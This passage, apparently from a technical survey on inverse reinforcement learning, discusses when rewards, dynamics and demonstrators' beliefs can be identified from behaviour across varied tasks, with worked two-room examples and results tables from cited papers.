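| Rewards differ | Running at a target speed, with a reward at every step | Finding a hidden goal on a semicircle |
| Dynamics differ | Crossing a field in varying wind | Escaping from a round room with a hidden exit |

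Ambiguity mainly affects the right-hand column. The general remedy is to run every agent's policy in every task, which requires new data. If only the rewards differ and the researchers know them, they can instead relabel the old data by replacing the rewards in a trajectory from one task with those the same states and actions would have earned in another.

When tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, an agent following a fixed policy that ignores the goal produces the same states and actions with the same probability in each task. Its trajectory therefore doesn't reveal which task it was performing, and can be reused for another task by relabelling it with that task's rewards. If the dynamics differ, the next states would have been different too, so changing the rewards is not enough.

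In the experiments, relabelling made a large difference when the goal was hidden but little difference when rewards came at every step. Without it, an agent searching the semicircle concluded that the goal was at the first point it reached. Relabelling cannot make up for missing data from places that no agent visited. A simulated four-legged robot scored 172 on the semicircle task when the training data began from many positions, but 99 when it all began from one. An observer trying to infer the rewards cannot use relabelling, because it requires knowing them.

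### Recognising the collector instead of the task

Many of these systems have a task encoder, a neural network that turns a stretch of recorded experience into a short list of numbers describing the task. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, showed that an encoder can learn to tell the training tasks apart without using the rewards. If the data for each goal come from an agent that heads for that goal, the encoder can identify the data set from the direction of travel alone. It then misidentifies the task when a different agent collects the data.

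They tested this by giving trained encoders experience from an agent that had learned a different task. The table compares the results with those for familiar collectors, and higher scores are better.

| Encoder | Target speed varies: familiar collector | Target speed varies: new collector | Dynamics vary: familiar collector | Dynamics vary: new collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31 | −243 | 259 | 255 |
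| FOCAL | −38 | −204 | 225 | 193 |
| CORRO (their method) | −34 | −90 | 302 | 284 |
| Trained with the true task descriptions | −32 | −32 | 233 | 221 |

The last row shows that the experience contained enough information to identify the target speed, but the other encoders had learned to rely on something else. When the dynamics varied, changing the collector mattered much less, as we would expect if the next states reveal the dynamics whichever collector acts. Even when the goal varied, the effect was sometimes small. On a task where a robot had to walk in a given direction, Offline PEARL's score fell only from 155 to 142.

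The kind of new collector also matters. With a collector that acted at random, Offline PEARL scored −35 on the target-speed task, almost as well as with a familiar one. This may be because the training data included every agent's early, nearly random attempts, where the encoder had to use the rewards to identify the task. A collector trained for another speed gives worse results than a random one because its behavior leads the encoder to infer the wrong task.

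CORRO's encoder uses single steps instead of whole trajectories. In training, it must pick the right task from alternatives with the same state and action but a different reward or next state, so it can't identify the task from the collector's behavior. Yuan and Lu found that most of the improvement came from using single steps. A version without matched states and actions still scored −98 with new collectors.

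In inverse reinforcement learning, these habits are useful because the observer sees no rewards and has only each demonstrator's behavior as evidence of its goal.

### Sorting demonstrations by goal

Suppose the demonstrations come from a few demonstrators with different goals in the same environment, without any record of who produced which. If group k makes up a share w_k of the demonstrations and has policy π_k, the probability that a given trajectory belongs to it is proportional to

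w_k · Π π_k(a_t|s_t).

The transition probabilities are the same for every group, so they cancel. Shaping terms also cancel because they leave the policies unchanged. The observer can therefore sort the demonstrations correctly without knowing which of the possible rewards is true, so correct sorting is not evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

Sorting trajectories by task requires more than one step per trajectory. If half of the agents in environment A like room 1 and half like room 2, a single step from the mixture is equally likely to head for either room, just as it would be if every agent were indifferent. With two steps per trajectory, both steps head for the same room 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for indifferent agents. The observer would need about 1,100 such trajectories for this difference to reach two standard errors.

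Expectation maximisation, a common method, starts from guessed rewards, assigns the demonstrations to groups, fits a new reward to each group and repeats. It can get stuck on a poor grouping. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, therefore start by clustering the demonstrations by their features, and prove that this gives nearly the best set of rewards if the groups behave differently enough.

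#### A separate reward for every demonstration

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each demonstration its own reward, so they don't have to choose the number of groups. In their first model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the strictly optimal value and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. They restrict the reward to nonnegative numbers, one per state, that sum to 1.

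This restriction removes the false reward (1, 2, 1, 0), which depends on the action, and it fixes the constant. But c is unknown, so the scale of the reward is still undetermined, as it is when λ is unknown. In environment A, rewards of 0 and 1 for the two rooms with c = 1 give the same behaviour as rewards of 0.25 and 0.75 with c = 2. The inferred reward therefore depends on what the observer assumed about c.

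In the experiments, policies computed from the inferred rewards did better than simple imitation, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. An older model that assumed a single reward for all demonstrations got slowly worse as tasks were added. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the policies in the same environment as the demonstrations, where any remaining shaping term would not have hurt performance.

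#### A hidden variable for the goal

The method of Yu and colleagues trains on many unlabelled demonstrations, then infers a new goal from a single one. One network estimates the hidden variable m from a trajectory, and a second computes a reward from the state, the action and m. The training is adversarial, as in AIRL, but the imitator also receives m. The reward network could otherwise fit an average goal without using m, so the training objective includes a term for mutual information, which is high when m can be worked out from the trajectories that the inferred reward produces.

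Yu and colleagues aim for a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In environment A, the false reward (1, 2, 1, 0) meets that standard. Recovering the true reward up to a constant further requires AIRL's assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state. The mutual-information term doesn't help, because a shaped reward produces the same trajectories as the unshaped one.

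Besides the goal, the hidden variable m can represent any other lasting difference between demonstrators that is visible in their trajectories, such as how randomly they act. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the hidden variable to change the dynamics as well as the reward, so in that setting two trajectories can differ even when their goals are the same.

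#### Features that all demonstrators share

People driving on the same road have different destinations but care about many of the same things, such as speed and distance from other cars. In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) write the reward of agent k as Φ(s,a)·w_k, where Φ is a list of features common to all agents and w_k is how much agent k cares about each. The method must learn both Φ and w_k, but each trajectory is labeled with the agent that produced it.

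It works through successor features, Ψ_k(s,a), which are the discounted totals of each feature that agent k will collect after taking action a in state s. Multiplying these by w_k gives the agent's Q-values. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust Ψ_k and w_k so that the resulting Q-values predict agent k's actions.
2. Adjust Φ so that it equals Ψ_k now minus γ times Ψ_k at the next step, for all agents at once.

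The first step determines Q-values only up to an added number that can differ between states. The second step turns that number into a shaping term in the features. Filos and colleagues state in their first theorem that the method finds "potentially-shaped" features that explain the demonstrations.

Sharing features reduces how many numbers are left undetermined. On the grid of 25 cells, ten unrelated goals leave 250 numbers free. If the ten rewards are weighted sums of the same two unknown features, each feature can have its own shaping function v, and the observer can usually change only 2·25 = 50 numbers without worsening the fit. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this number further. In the full method, the learner also acts in the environment and sees its own rewards. This rules out any shaping of its own reward but still leaves 25 numbers free, so the other agents' goals remain ambiguous.

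An agent can still use the ambiguous features. It judges how well another driver's policy would serve its own goal by multiplying that driver's successor features by its own weights. A shaping term adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it doesn't change how the actions rank. But successor features also depend on the dynamics, so the agent has to relearn them if the road changes.

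#### Sorting by behaviour first

The most recent of these methods, from *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026), trains a network to place similar trajectories close together, divides them into clusters and only then infers rewards, by running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on each cluster. It does not require the number of goals in advance, unlike an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL. On a hopping robot with three true groups, Ess-InfoGAIL got a perfect matching score of 1 when the number was set to three, but its score fell to 0.58 when the number was set to six and 0.42 when it was set to twelve.

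The new method sorted the trajectories perfectly for three of five simulated robots. For a robot arm reaching for six targets, it found twelve clusters, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow up or down. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery about the data, and it is useful to someone who wants to control the elbow. But twelve is the wrong number of goals, because the true reward depends on the position of the fingertip and not on the elbow. Clustering by behaviour separates any trajectories that look different enough, even if one policy produced them all.

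They also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, using a distance that ignores reward shaping and scale. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.71 for two unrelated rewards.

| Robot | Match with the true groups | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Reaching arm | 0.84 | 0.71 |

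The distances are for the better of two ways of learning the rewards. Even the smallest distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 with the true reward, and for the hopper, whose trajectories the method sorted without error, the correlation is about 0.36. The distance ignores shaping, so this error is in addition to the usual ambiguity. For the arm, the elbow-up and elbow-down rewards were each unrelated to the true reward because each penalised the other position. Taking the higher of the two at each point reduced the distance to 0.54.

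### When the actions are missing

Videos show what happens but usually not which controls somebody pressed. If one person watches a television and the channel changes, an observer can't tell whether the viewer used the remote or the set is faulty. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) shows that observing several demonstrators can resolve this ambiguity. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers affect the set only through the remote, the difference must come from their choices.

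In each state s, the next-state probabilities for demonstrator e are a mixture:

P(s'|s, e) = Σ T(s'|s,a) π_e(a|s).

The observer sees the left-hand side and wants to recover both factors on the right. With one demonstrator, this is impossible. If an agent leaves a room half of the time, it may be choosing with equal probability between a button that always makes it leave and one that always makes it stay, or between two buttons that make it leave with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. With several demonstrators who share the dynamics, their next-state distributions at each state form a matrix, which the observer must factor into a matrix of transitions and a matrix of policies.

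Many factorisations are usually possible. Schur chooses the one in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume, so that the effects are as similar as the data allow. He proves that this recovers the true transitions and policies, except for the names of the actions, if the observer knows the number of actions, the actions' effects are linearly independent, and the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered". The names may be mixed up differently in each state. In a continuous state space where effects vary smoothly, a single renaming covers all states, and a few labelled actions are enough to determine it.

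The condition on the policies is demanding. It implies that in every state, each action must be one that some demonstrator never takes. Soft-optimal demonstrators take every action sometimes, so they never satisfy it. The agents that like room 2 and room 1 leave room 1 of environment A with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, and the method misreads them:

| | Chance of leaving room 1 with each button | First agent's choice | Second agent's choice |
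|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 and 1 | Second button 62 percent of the time | Second button 38 percent of the time |
| Smallest-volume answer | 0.38 and 0.62 | Always the second button | Always the first button |

The two agents are undecided and their buttons are reliable, but the method infers that the agents are decided and the buttons unreliable. This error shrinks as the agents become more decisive. At λ = 0.1, the method infers that the second button works 99 percent of the time.

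Schur's method does not infer rewards, but an observer could use its output to do so. Two strictly optimal agents with opposite goals satisfy the condition in both rooms and reveal exactly what the buttons do. The observer can then infer from their policies only that one prefers room 2 and the other room 1, assuming neither cares about the buttons. Soft-optimal agents would reveal how strong these preferences are, up to shaping, but only to an observer who already knows what the buttons do.

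## What known goals reveal about the demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator in environment A believes that "switch" moves it only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. It believes "stay" always works, and it still gets a reward of R for each step in room 2. Most methods for inferring rewards compute the demonstrator's Q-values from the real dynamics, which amounts to assuming p = 1.

Let D be the difference in value between the rooms, V(2) − V(1). With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the log-odds of "switch" are 0.5pD in room 1 and −0.5pD in room 2. Putting these into the equations for the two values gives D = R + 0.5D − 0.5pD, so D = 2R/(1 + p), and the log-odds of "switch" in room 1 are

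pR/(1 + p).

If R = 1 and p = 1, this is 0.5, as before. If R = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 1/3, and the demonstrator switches with probability 0.58 instead of 0.62. R = 2/3 and p = 1 also give 1/3, so an observer who assumes that the demonstrator trusts the switch will infer that room 2 is worth 2/3. A longer log can't correct this error, because the log-odds in room 2 are the same number with a minus sign.

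The observer's mistake leads to a wrong prediction when the demonstrator's beliefs change. If the demonstrator comes to believe that the switch always works, it will switch with probability 0.62, but the observer will still predict 0.58. In larger environments, this kind of mistake can change what the demonstrator seems to want. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may dislike lifts, or may think the lift is broken.

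If the observer knows that R = 1, it can instead use the log-odds ℓ to solve for the demonstrator's belief, p = ℓ/(1 − ℓ). Log-odds of 1/3 give p = 0.5. The observer can then use this belief to interpret tasks with unknown goals. If the same demonstrator switches in room 1 with log-odds of −1/6 in a later task, room 2 must be worth −0.5 in that task. An observer who assumed that the demonstrator trusted the switch would infer −0.33.

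### How far known goals can go

The calculation worked because the observer knew that the demonstrator trusted "stay". Without this knowledge, even an unlimited number of known goals may not be enough. Let T_stay and T_switch be the transition matrices that the demonstrator believes in, and let u_g(s) = r_g(s,stay) − λ log π_g(stay|s) for each goal g. The observer can calculate u_g from the known reward and the observed policy. The equation for a soft-optimal policy then gives V_g = (I − γT_stay)⁻¹u_g, and comparing the two actions gives

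λ log [π_g(switch|s) / π_g(stay|s)] = r_g(s,switch) − r_g(s,stay) + γ(K u_g)(s),

where K = (T_switch − T_stay)(I − γT_stay)⁻¹.

The only unknown here is the matrix K, and the beliefs affect the policies only through it. The observer can determine K from enough different goals, but can't learn anything else from goals of the form r(s,a). For almost any other guess about T_stay, some T_switch gives the same K, provided all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Within that limit, |S|(|S| − 1) numbers remain free, which is two of the four in the two rooms.

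For example, a demonstrator who believes that "stay" always works and "switch" works half the time acts exactly like one who believes that "stay" works 80 percent of the time and "switch" works 90 percent of the time. The second demonstrator sees less difference in value between the rooms because it can't count on remaining in either, but it expects "switch" to work more often. These two effects cancel for every goal. If a demonstrator believes that both buttons always work, no other beliefs would produce the same behavior, because they would require a probability above 1.

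The ambiguity disappears if the observer knows what the demonstrator believes about one action, because K then determines the rest. The observer can also remove it by setting goals that refer to a particular transition, such as a bonus for pressing "stay" in room 1 and ending up in room 2. This bonus would change the behaviour of the demonstrator who thinks that "stay" sometimes fails, but not of the one who thinks it always works.

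### Beliefs about a lunar lander

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine fitted beliefs of this kind to data. Their method gives each known task its own Q-function but uses one set of believed dynamics for all tasks. It searches for the dynamics and Q-functions that make the observed actions most probable, with a penalty wherever the Q-values are inconsistent with those dynamics.

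A single task often leaves many beliefs possible. If all the tasks are "go to the top left corner", the data may fit a user who thinks every button leads to the best next cell. The researchers therefore used several tasks. They also tried assuming that users confuse the real actions with each other but do not imagine new effects.

They first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 cells, any of which could be the target. The users had mixed up what the four direction buttons did. The method recovered their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and it did better when a user had the same wrong beliefs in every cell than when the beliefs varied between cells. These users thought the effect of each button was certain, which may have helped, since certainty also removed the ambiguity in the two rooms. In another simulation, the user thought that the arrow keys set an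 object's speed when they really set its acceleration, and the method recovered exactly this misconception.

The researchers then inferred rewards from the users with scrambled buttons. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the users knew the real dynamics, failed. It gave accurate rewards once the researchers replaced the real dynamics with the users' beliefs, which they had inferred from the known tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. In principle, the method for inferring beliefs can also work when the rewards are unknown, but the researchers found that the problem was then usually too hard.

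The human test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people played it with nine landing sites, each serving as a known task. They tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity, and the model that best fitted their play was a slower version of the game. The researchers then used this model to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen in the slower game and chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one.

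With this help, the players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The better landings are weaker evidence about the player's beliefs than they seem. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. Slow reactions could also explain the result, since a player who understands the physics perfectly but can't press keys fast enough might look like someone playing a slower game. The researchers mention that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simplified version because the full one is too much to compute. The difference hardly matters for helping the player, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether explaining the physics would prevent crashes.

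### Either-or goals

If a machine accepts any goal as an instruction, an observer can choose goals that each reveal one of the machine's beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the machine's responses reveal the environment's transition probabilities if the machine is good enough at long tasks.

The goals are made up of sequences of conditions, such as "reach room 1, press 'switch', be in room 2 at the next step, then return to room 1". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

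To find the probability p that "switch" works in room 1, the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals:

- press "stay" first, and then have the switch work at most k times in n attempts;
- press "switch" first, and then have it work more than k times in n attempts.

The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and nothing else depends on that action. The number of successes has a binomial distribution, and a perfect agent chooses the first goal when that number is more likely to be at most k than above k. As k rises from 0 to n, the agent switches to the first goal when k reaches the median, which is close to np. If p = 0.7 and n = 10, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so the agent switches at k = 7. The estimate of p is then (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

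With goals of depth up to n, the error in the estimated probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

One attempt uses two levels of depth, so 100 attempts need a depth of 201. At that depth, the error is at most about 0.05 if δ = 0.1 and p = 0.7. For any failure rate below 1, the bound goes to zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on very long tasks. The bound is weak for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large if the true probability is 0.001.

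These goals aren't affected by the ambiguity in K because they count particular transitions. The observer also needs to assume only that the agent performs well, not that it is soft-optimal or maximises any reward.

#### Why one-step agents escape

An agent that handles only one-step goals does not need to know any transition probability. Suppose the observer asks it to be in room 2 at the next step and it presses "switch" in room 1. This shows that "switch" is at least as likely to work as "stay", but both actions could have a 0.01 probability of leading to room 2, or both could have a 0.99 probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no set of one-step goals reveals more about any single transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of that probability.

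The agent in this proof always takes the same action for a given goal. If it instead chose at random in the soft-optimal way, the observer could also infer the differences between the buttons' chances of success, but still not the chances themselves.

#### Real dynamics or believed dynamics?

The theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the recovered probabilities are approximately the real ones. Richens and colleagues point out that we can instead assume only that the agent acts well given its own beliefs about the environment. The same algorithm then returns the dynamics the agent believes in, whether or not they are true. The demonstrator that doubts the switch would choose "at most five successes in ten" over "more than five", and the observer would learn of its doubt from that choice.

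Their experiment fits this second reading. They trained agents on random walks in environments with 20 states and five actions, and each agent planned with a model built from its own experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for a simpler version of the algorithm.

| Training steps | Goal depth setting 10 | Goal depth setting 100 | Goal depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
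| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Using deeper goals soon stops helping, but training the agent longer continues to help. An agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each action in each state only about five times, so its model must be wrong. The error that remains at great depth is therefore probably the agent's rather than the observer's. Every agent also failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ, so the method worked better than the theorem guarantees.

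The recovered model does not show how the agent works inside, because the agent's policy could contain that information without the agent using it to plan. The agent must also adopt the observer's goals, which is easier to arrange with a machine than with a mouse or a stranger whose travel records are being studied.

#### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent that chooses between the two goals by coin toss would meet the standard but reveal nothing. The bounds are somewhat looser. For the switch with p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the error is at most about 0.07.

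The result also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in and, surprisingly, even when all states look the same. After the first action, the agent can achieve these goals by pressing buttons at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only real decision is which goal to choose, which requires knowing the probability. The goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, it could act optimally without knowing the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could recover in that case.

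He also simplifies the goals. The agent chooses between getting r successes in a row and getting s failures in a row, which have maximum probabilities of pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. If p = 0.7, the agent prefers three successes (0.343) to one failure (0.3), but prefers one failure to four successes (0.240). From these two choices alone, the observer can conclude that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. The error for such goals falls roughly as log n/n for a perfect agent, and at the same rate for an imperfect agent that never randomises and has a failure rate below one half.

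#### One transition at a time

A general agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any given failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. The paper concludes that a guarantee covering all goals is too strong a requirement, and certifies individual transitions instead.

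For each transition, the researchers ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If the agent's choices pass a test, the error is at most of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. In their example with n = 100, this bound is 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31 percent for the earlier bound. In a maze with 625 cells, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both tasks involved transitions that had passed the test. When the researchers put the important objects at transitions that had failed it, the agents often got stuck in loops.

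The observer needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the agent. The test can therefore confirm that an agent knows something the observer also knows, but it can't reveal dynamics that only the agent knows. When a transition fails the test, the observer can't tell whether the agent has a false belief or planned badly. Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would have been good.

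### Dynamics from value estimates

Some artificial agents keep their Q-values in a neural network that the observer can read. Reading them gives more information than watching behaviour, which reveals only differences in Q-values within a state. In the two rooms, "switch" in room 1 has a Q-value of 1.47 and an immediate reward of 0. The next state must therefore be worth 1.47/0.5, or about 2.95. That is the value of room 2, so the switch works. The observer can also tell apart the two demonstrators with the same K, since the difference in value between the rooms is 1.33 for the one who trusts "stay" and 0.95 for the other.

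Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out how many goals this takes. In their version the agent gets its reward on arrival. Each Q-value is then an average, over the possible next states, of the reward there plus γ times the value of continuing:

Q(s,a,g) = Σ T(s'|s,a) [r(s',g) + γV(s',g)].

With the Q-values, the policy and the rewards known, this is one linear equation per goal for the transition probabilities of each action.

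| Dynamics, with finitely many states | Number of goals that suffices for almost all rewards |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most N possible next states, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N possible next states, but the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any | As many as there are states |

One goal is enough in a deterministic environment if no two states have the same bracketed total, because the observer only has to find the state whose total matches the Q-value. In a maze where only the exit has a reward, many cells are equally far from the exit and have the same value, so one such goal is often not enough. Adding a little random noise to the rewards removes these ties. In random environments with four or more states, watching many policies or discount factors under one goal is not enough in general, and the goals themselves have to differ.

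The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory suggests. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a four-room grid from one goal when moves were reliable, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported anywhere. They also trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. A policy planned using only this model could bring the joints to a target velocity almost optimally, although none of the training goals involved velocity.

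In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, they trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The agents may have learned the same misconception, or the extraction method may have introduced the same error into both. An observer would need to know which explanation is right before attributing beliefs to the agents.

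### The same behaviour, different planners

False beliefs, habit, short-sightedness and mistakes in reasoning can all lead people to depart from optimal behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) therefore treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that many pairs of planner and reward explain the same behaviour and that preferring simple explanations is not enough to find the true pair.

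The demonstrator who switches in room 1 with probability 0.62 could be a soft-optimal agent that likes room 2, or an agent that soft-optimally *avoids* reward and for which room 2 is worth −1. It could also care only about the next button press, or have a fixed habit and no preferences. All four explanations fit the behavior perfectly, but they imply very different things about what would be good for the demonstrator.

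The true explanation may not be the simplest. A program that contains the true planner and the true reward needs only a small, fixed number of extra lines to compute the policy, so the shortest program for the policy alone is at most that much longer. Calling the policy a habit and setting the reward to zero adds only a few more lines, so the habit explanation is always close to the simplest one available. The true explanation may be much longer, because it has to describe all the ways a person's reasoning goes wrong.

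#### Does variation help?

The table gives the probability of "switch" in room 1 under each explanation, assuming the planner stays the same. In the last column, the observer adds a known reward of 2 for every step in room 1.

| Planner and reward | Environment A | Controls swapped | Known bonus in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward; room 2 is worth 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Avoids reward; room 2 is worth −1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
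| Ignores the future; likes its usual buttons | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Habit; no preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Changing the dynamics distinguishes the first two explanations from the last two, but it cannot distinguish the first from the second, because an agent that avoids the opposite of a reward behaves the same way in every environment as an agent that seeks the reward. Cao and colleagues can identify the reward up to a constant from two environments only because they assume that the demonstrator seeks it.

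Even the habit explanation fits the demonstrations if we allow a separate habit for each environment. The observer has more policies to explain, but can still list them as habits and set the reward to zero. Varying the dynamics rules out planners only if we assume that the demonstrator uses the same planner, from some limited class, in every environment.

Varying unknown goals does not help either, since the observer can reverse all of them together with the planner and still predict the same behaviour. A known bonus does distinguish the agent that seeks reward from the one that avoids it, and a known bonus for a particular button would distinguish the third explanation from the fourth. But the observer has to know that the bonus is good for the demonstrator, and behaviour alone can't establish this. If we pay someone to go to room 1 and they stay away, they may be avoiding reward, or they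 may not want our money. The observer needs another source of information about the goal, such as the design of a game or what the person says.

Players' beliefs could be inferred from Lunar Lander because everyone accepted that the players wanted to land between the flags. A crash was therefore evidence about how they flew, not about what they wanted.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

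Most researchers assume a planner, usually a soft-optimal one with correct beliefs, and hope that it is close enough. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise several results that suggest this is risky. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that an incorrect model of the demonstrator almost always leads to an incorrect reward. If one assumes soft optimality, even the inferred best actions are reliable only for demonstrators who take the best actions most often, which excludes the person who believes that the controls are swapped and so usually takes the worst action. Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters.

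A similar effect can occur in the two rooms when the buttons are nearly equivalent. Suppose the demonstrator believes that "switch" moves it to the other room with probability 0.51 and "stay" does so with probability 0.49. It prefers room 2 by 1 point, so in room 1 it presses "switch" slightly more often, with log-odds of 0.01. An observer who thinks the demonstrator holds these two probabilities the other way round is wrong by only 0.02 on each, but infers that room 2 is worth −1, which exactly reverses the demonstrator's goal.

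This example is extreme because the demonstrator has so little influence over where it goes. If the buttons work well, an error of 0.02 makes little difference.

### Learning the planner from labelled goals

If the observer can watch people perform tasks whose rewards it knows, it can try to learn the planner as well. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in small gridworlds. They trained a neural network that imitates planning to predict a demonstrator's policy from the known reward. Given a new policy, they searched for the reward that made the network predict it. The network could learn a bias nobody had described in advance, provided it could represent that bias. The method works only when the states can be listed in a table.

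*Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner. It trains on behaviour in many tasks, along with the known reward of some states in each task. One network summarises the behaviour in a task, and another predicts the reward of any state from that summary. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. The behaviour can be something other than an attempt at the task, such as a gesture.

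Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the prediction converges to the average reward among all the tasks that could have produced the observed behaviour. The policy that is best for this average reward also has the highest expected return given the behaviour. Suppose half of the demonstrators with log-odds of 1/3 trust the switch and value room 2 at 2/3, while the other half doubt it and value room 2 at 1. The method will then predict 5/6 for all of them, which is the best available guess even though it is wrong for both groups.

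The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds the best fit, and that the labelled states come from everywhere the agent might go. Most importantly, it assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. A score of 1 means it got all the way to the goal, and 0 means it got no closer. The demonstrations in the table circled around a wrong position, and all the standard imitation methods scored 0 or less with them.

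| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks with 1,000 labelled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| The true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The method also learned to pick and place from gestures in which the arm only reached towards the goal, scoring 0.82. In other reaching tests, the demonstrator reliably went to the wrong place, in the most extreme case to the mirror image of the goal. The method did well whenever the goal could be inferred from where the demonstrator went. An agent that goes to the mirror image is much like the agent that avoids reward, and the labels allowed the method to interpret its behavior correctly.

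Most failures occurred where the labelled states had gaps. The inferred reward could be high where the true reward was low, and the robot learned to go there. The new method matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method in every case on their gridworld benchmark, which has six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisy version of each.

This partially answers Armstrong and Mindermann. The observer no longer has to assume a particular planner, only that new demonstrators plan in the same way as the labelled ones. If all the training demonstrators pointed to the mirror image of the goal and a new one points straight at it, the method will infer the wrong goal with high confidence. More unlabelled demonstrations from the new demonstrator won't correct the mistake, but a single task whose goal the observer knows could reveal it. In a simulator, such labels take almost no effort to produce. Outside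 the laboratory, someone has to label people's goals, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to do this when the rewards themselves are only estimates from ratings, preferences or facial expressions.

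## When goals and dynamics vary together

In records of everyday behavior, goals and dynamics often change together. A driver who goes skiing in winter and swimming in summer has a different destination and a different road surface in each season. What an observer can learn from such records depends on which changes count as changes of goal, which depends on what the observer includes in the state.

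### Where the line falls

Researchers who train one agent on many tasks often use a contextual Markov decision process. The context is whatever differs between tasks, such as the layout of a maze or the object to fetch, and stays fixed within an episode. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines the model as a set of decision processes that share states and actions, and the context determines which one applies. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead includes the context in the state. Both definitions allow the same behaviour, but they separate the goal from the dynamics differently.

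If we include the layout of the two rooms in the state, there are four states: rooms 1 and 2 in layout A, and rooms 1 and 2 in layout B. No action takes the agent from one layout to the other. Environments A and B are now two parts of one environment, and the layout only determines where the agent starts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that we can always redescribe a set of tasks this way if the agent can see everything that affects its rewards and transitions.

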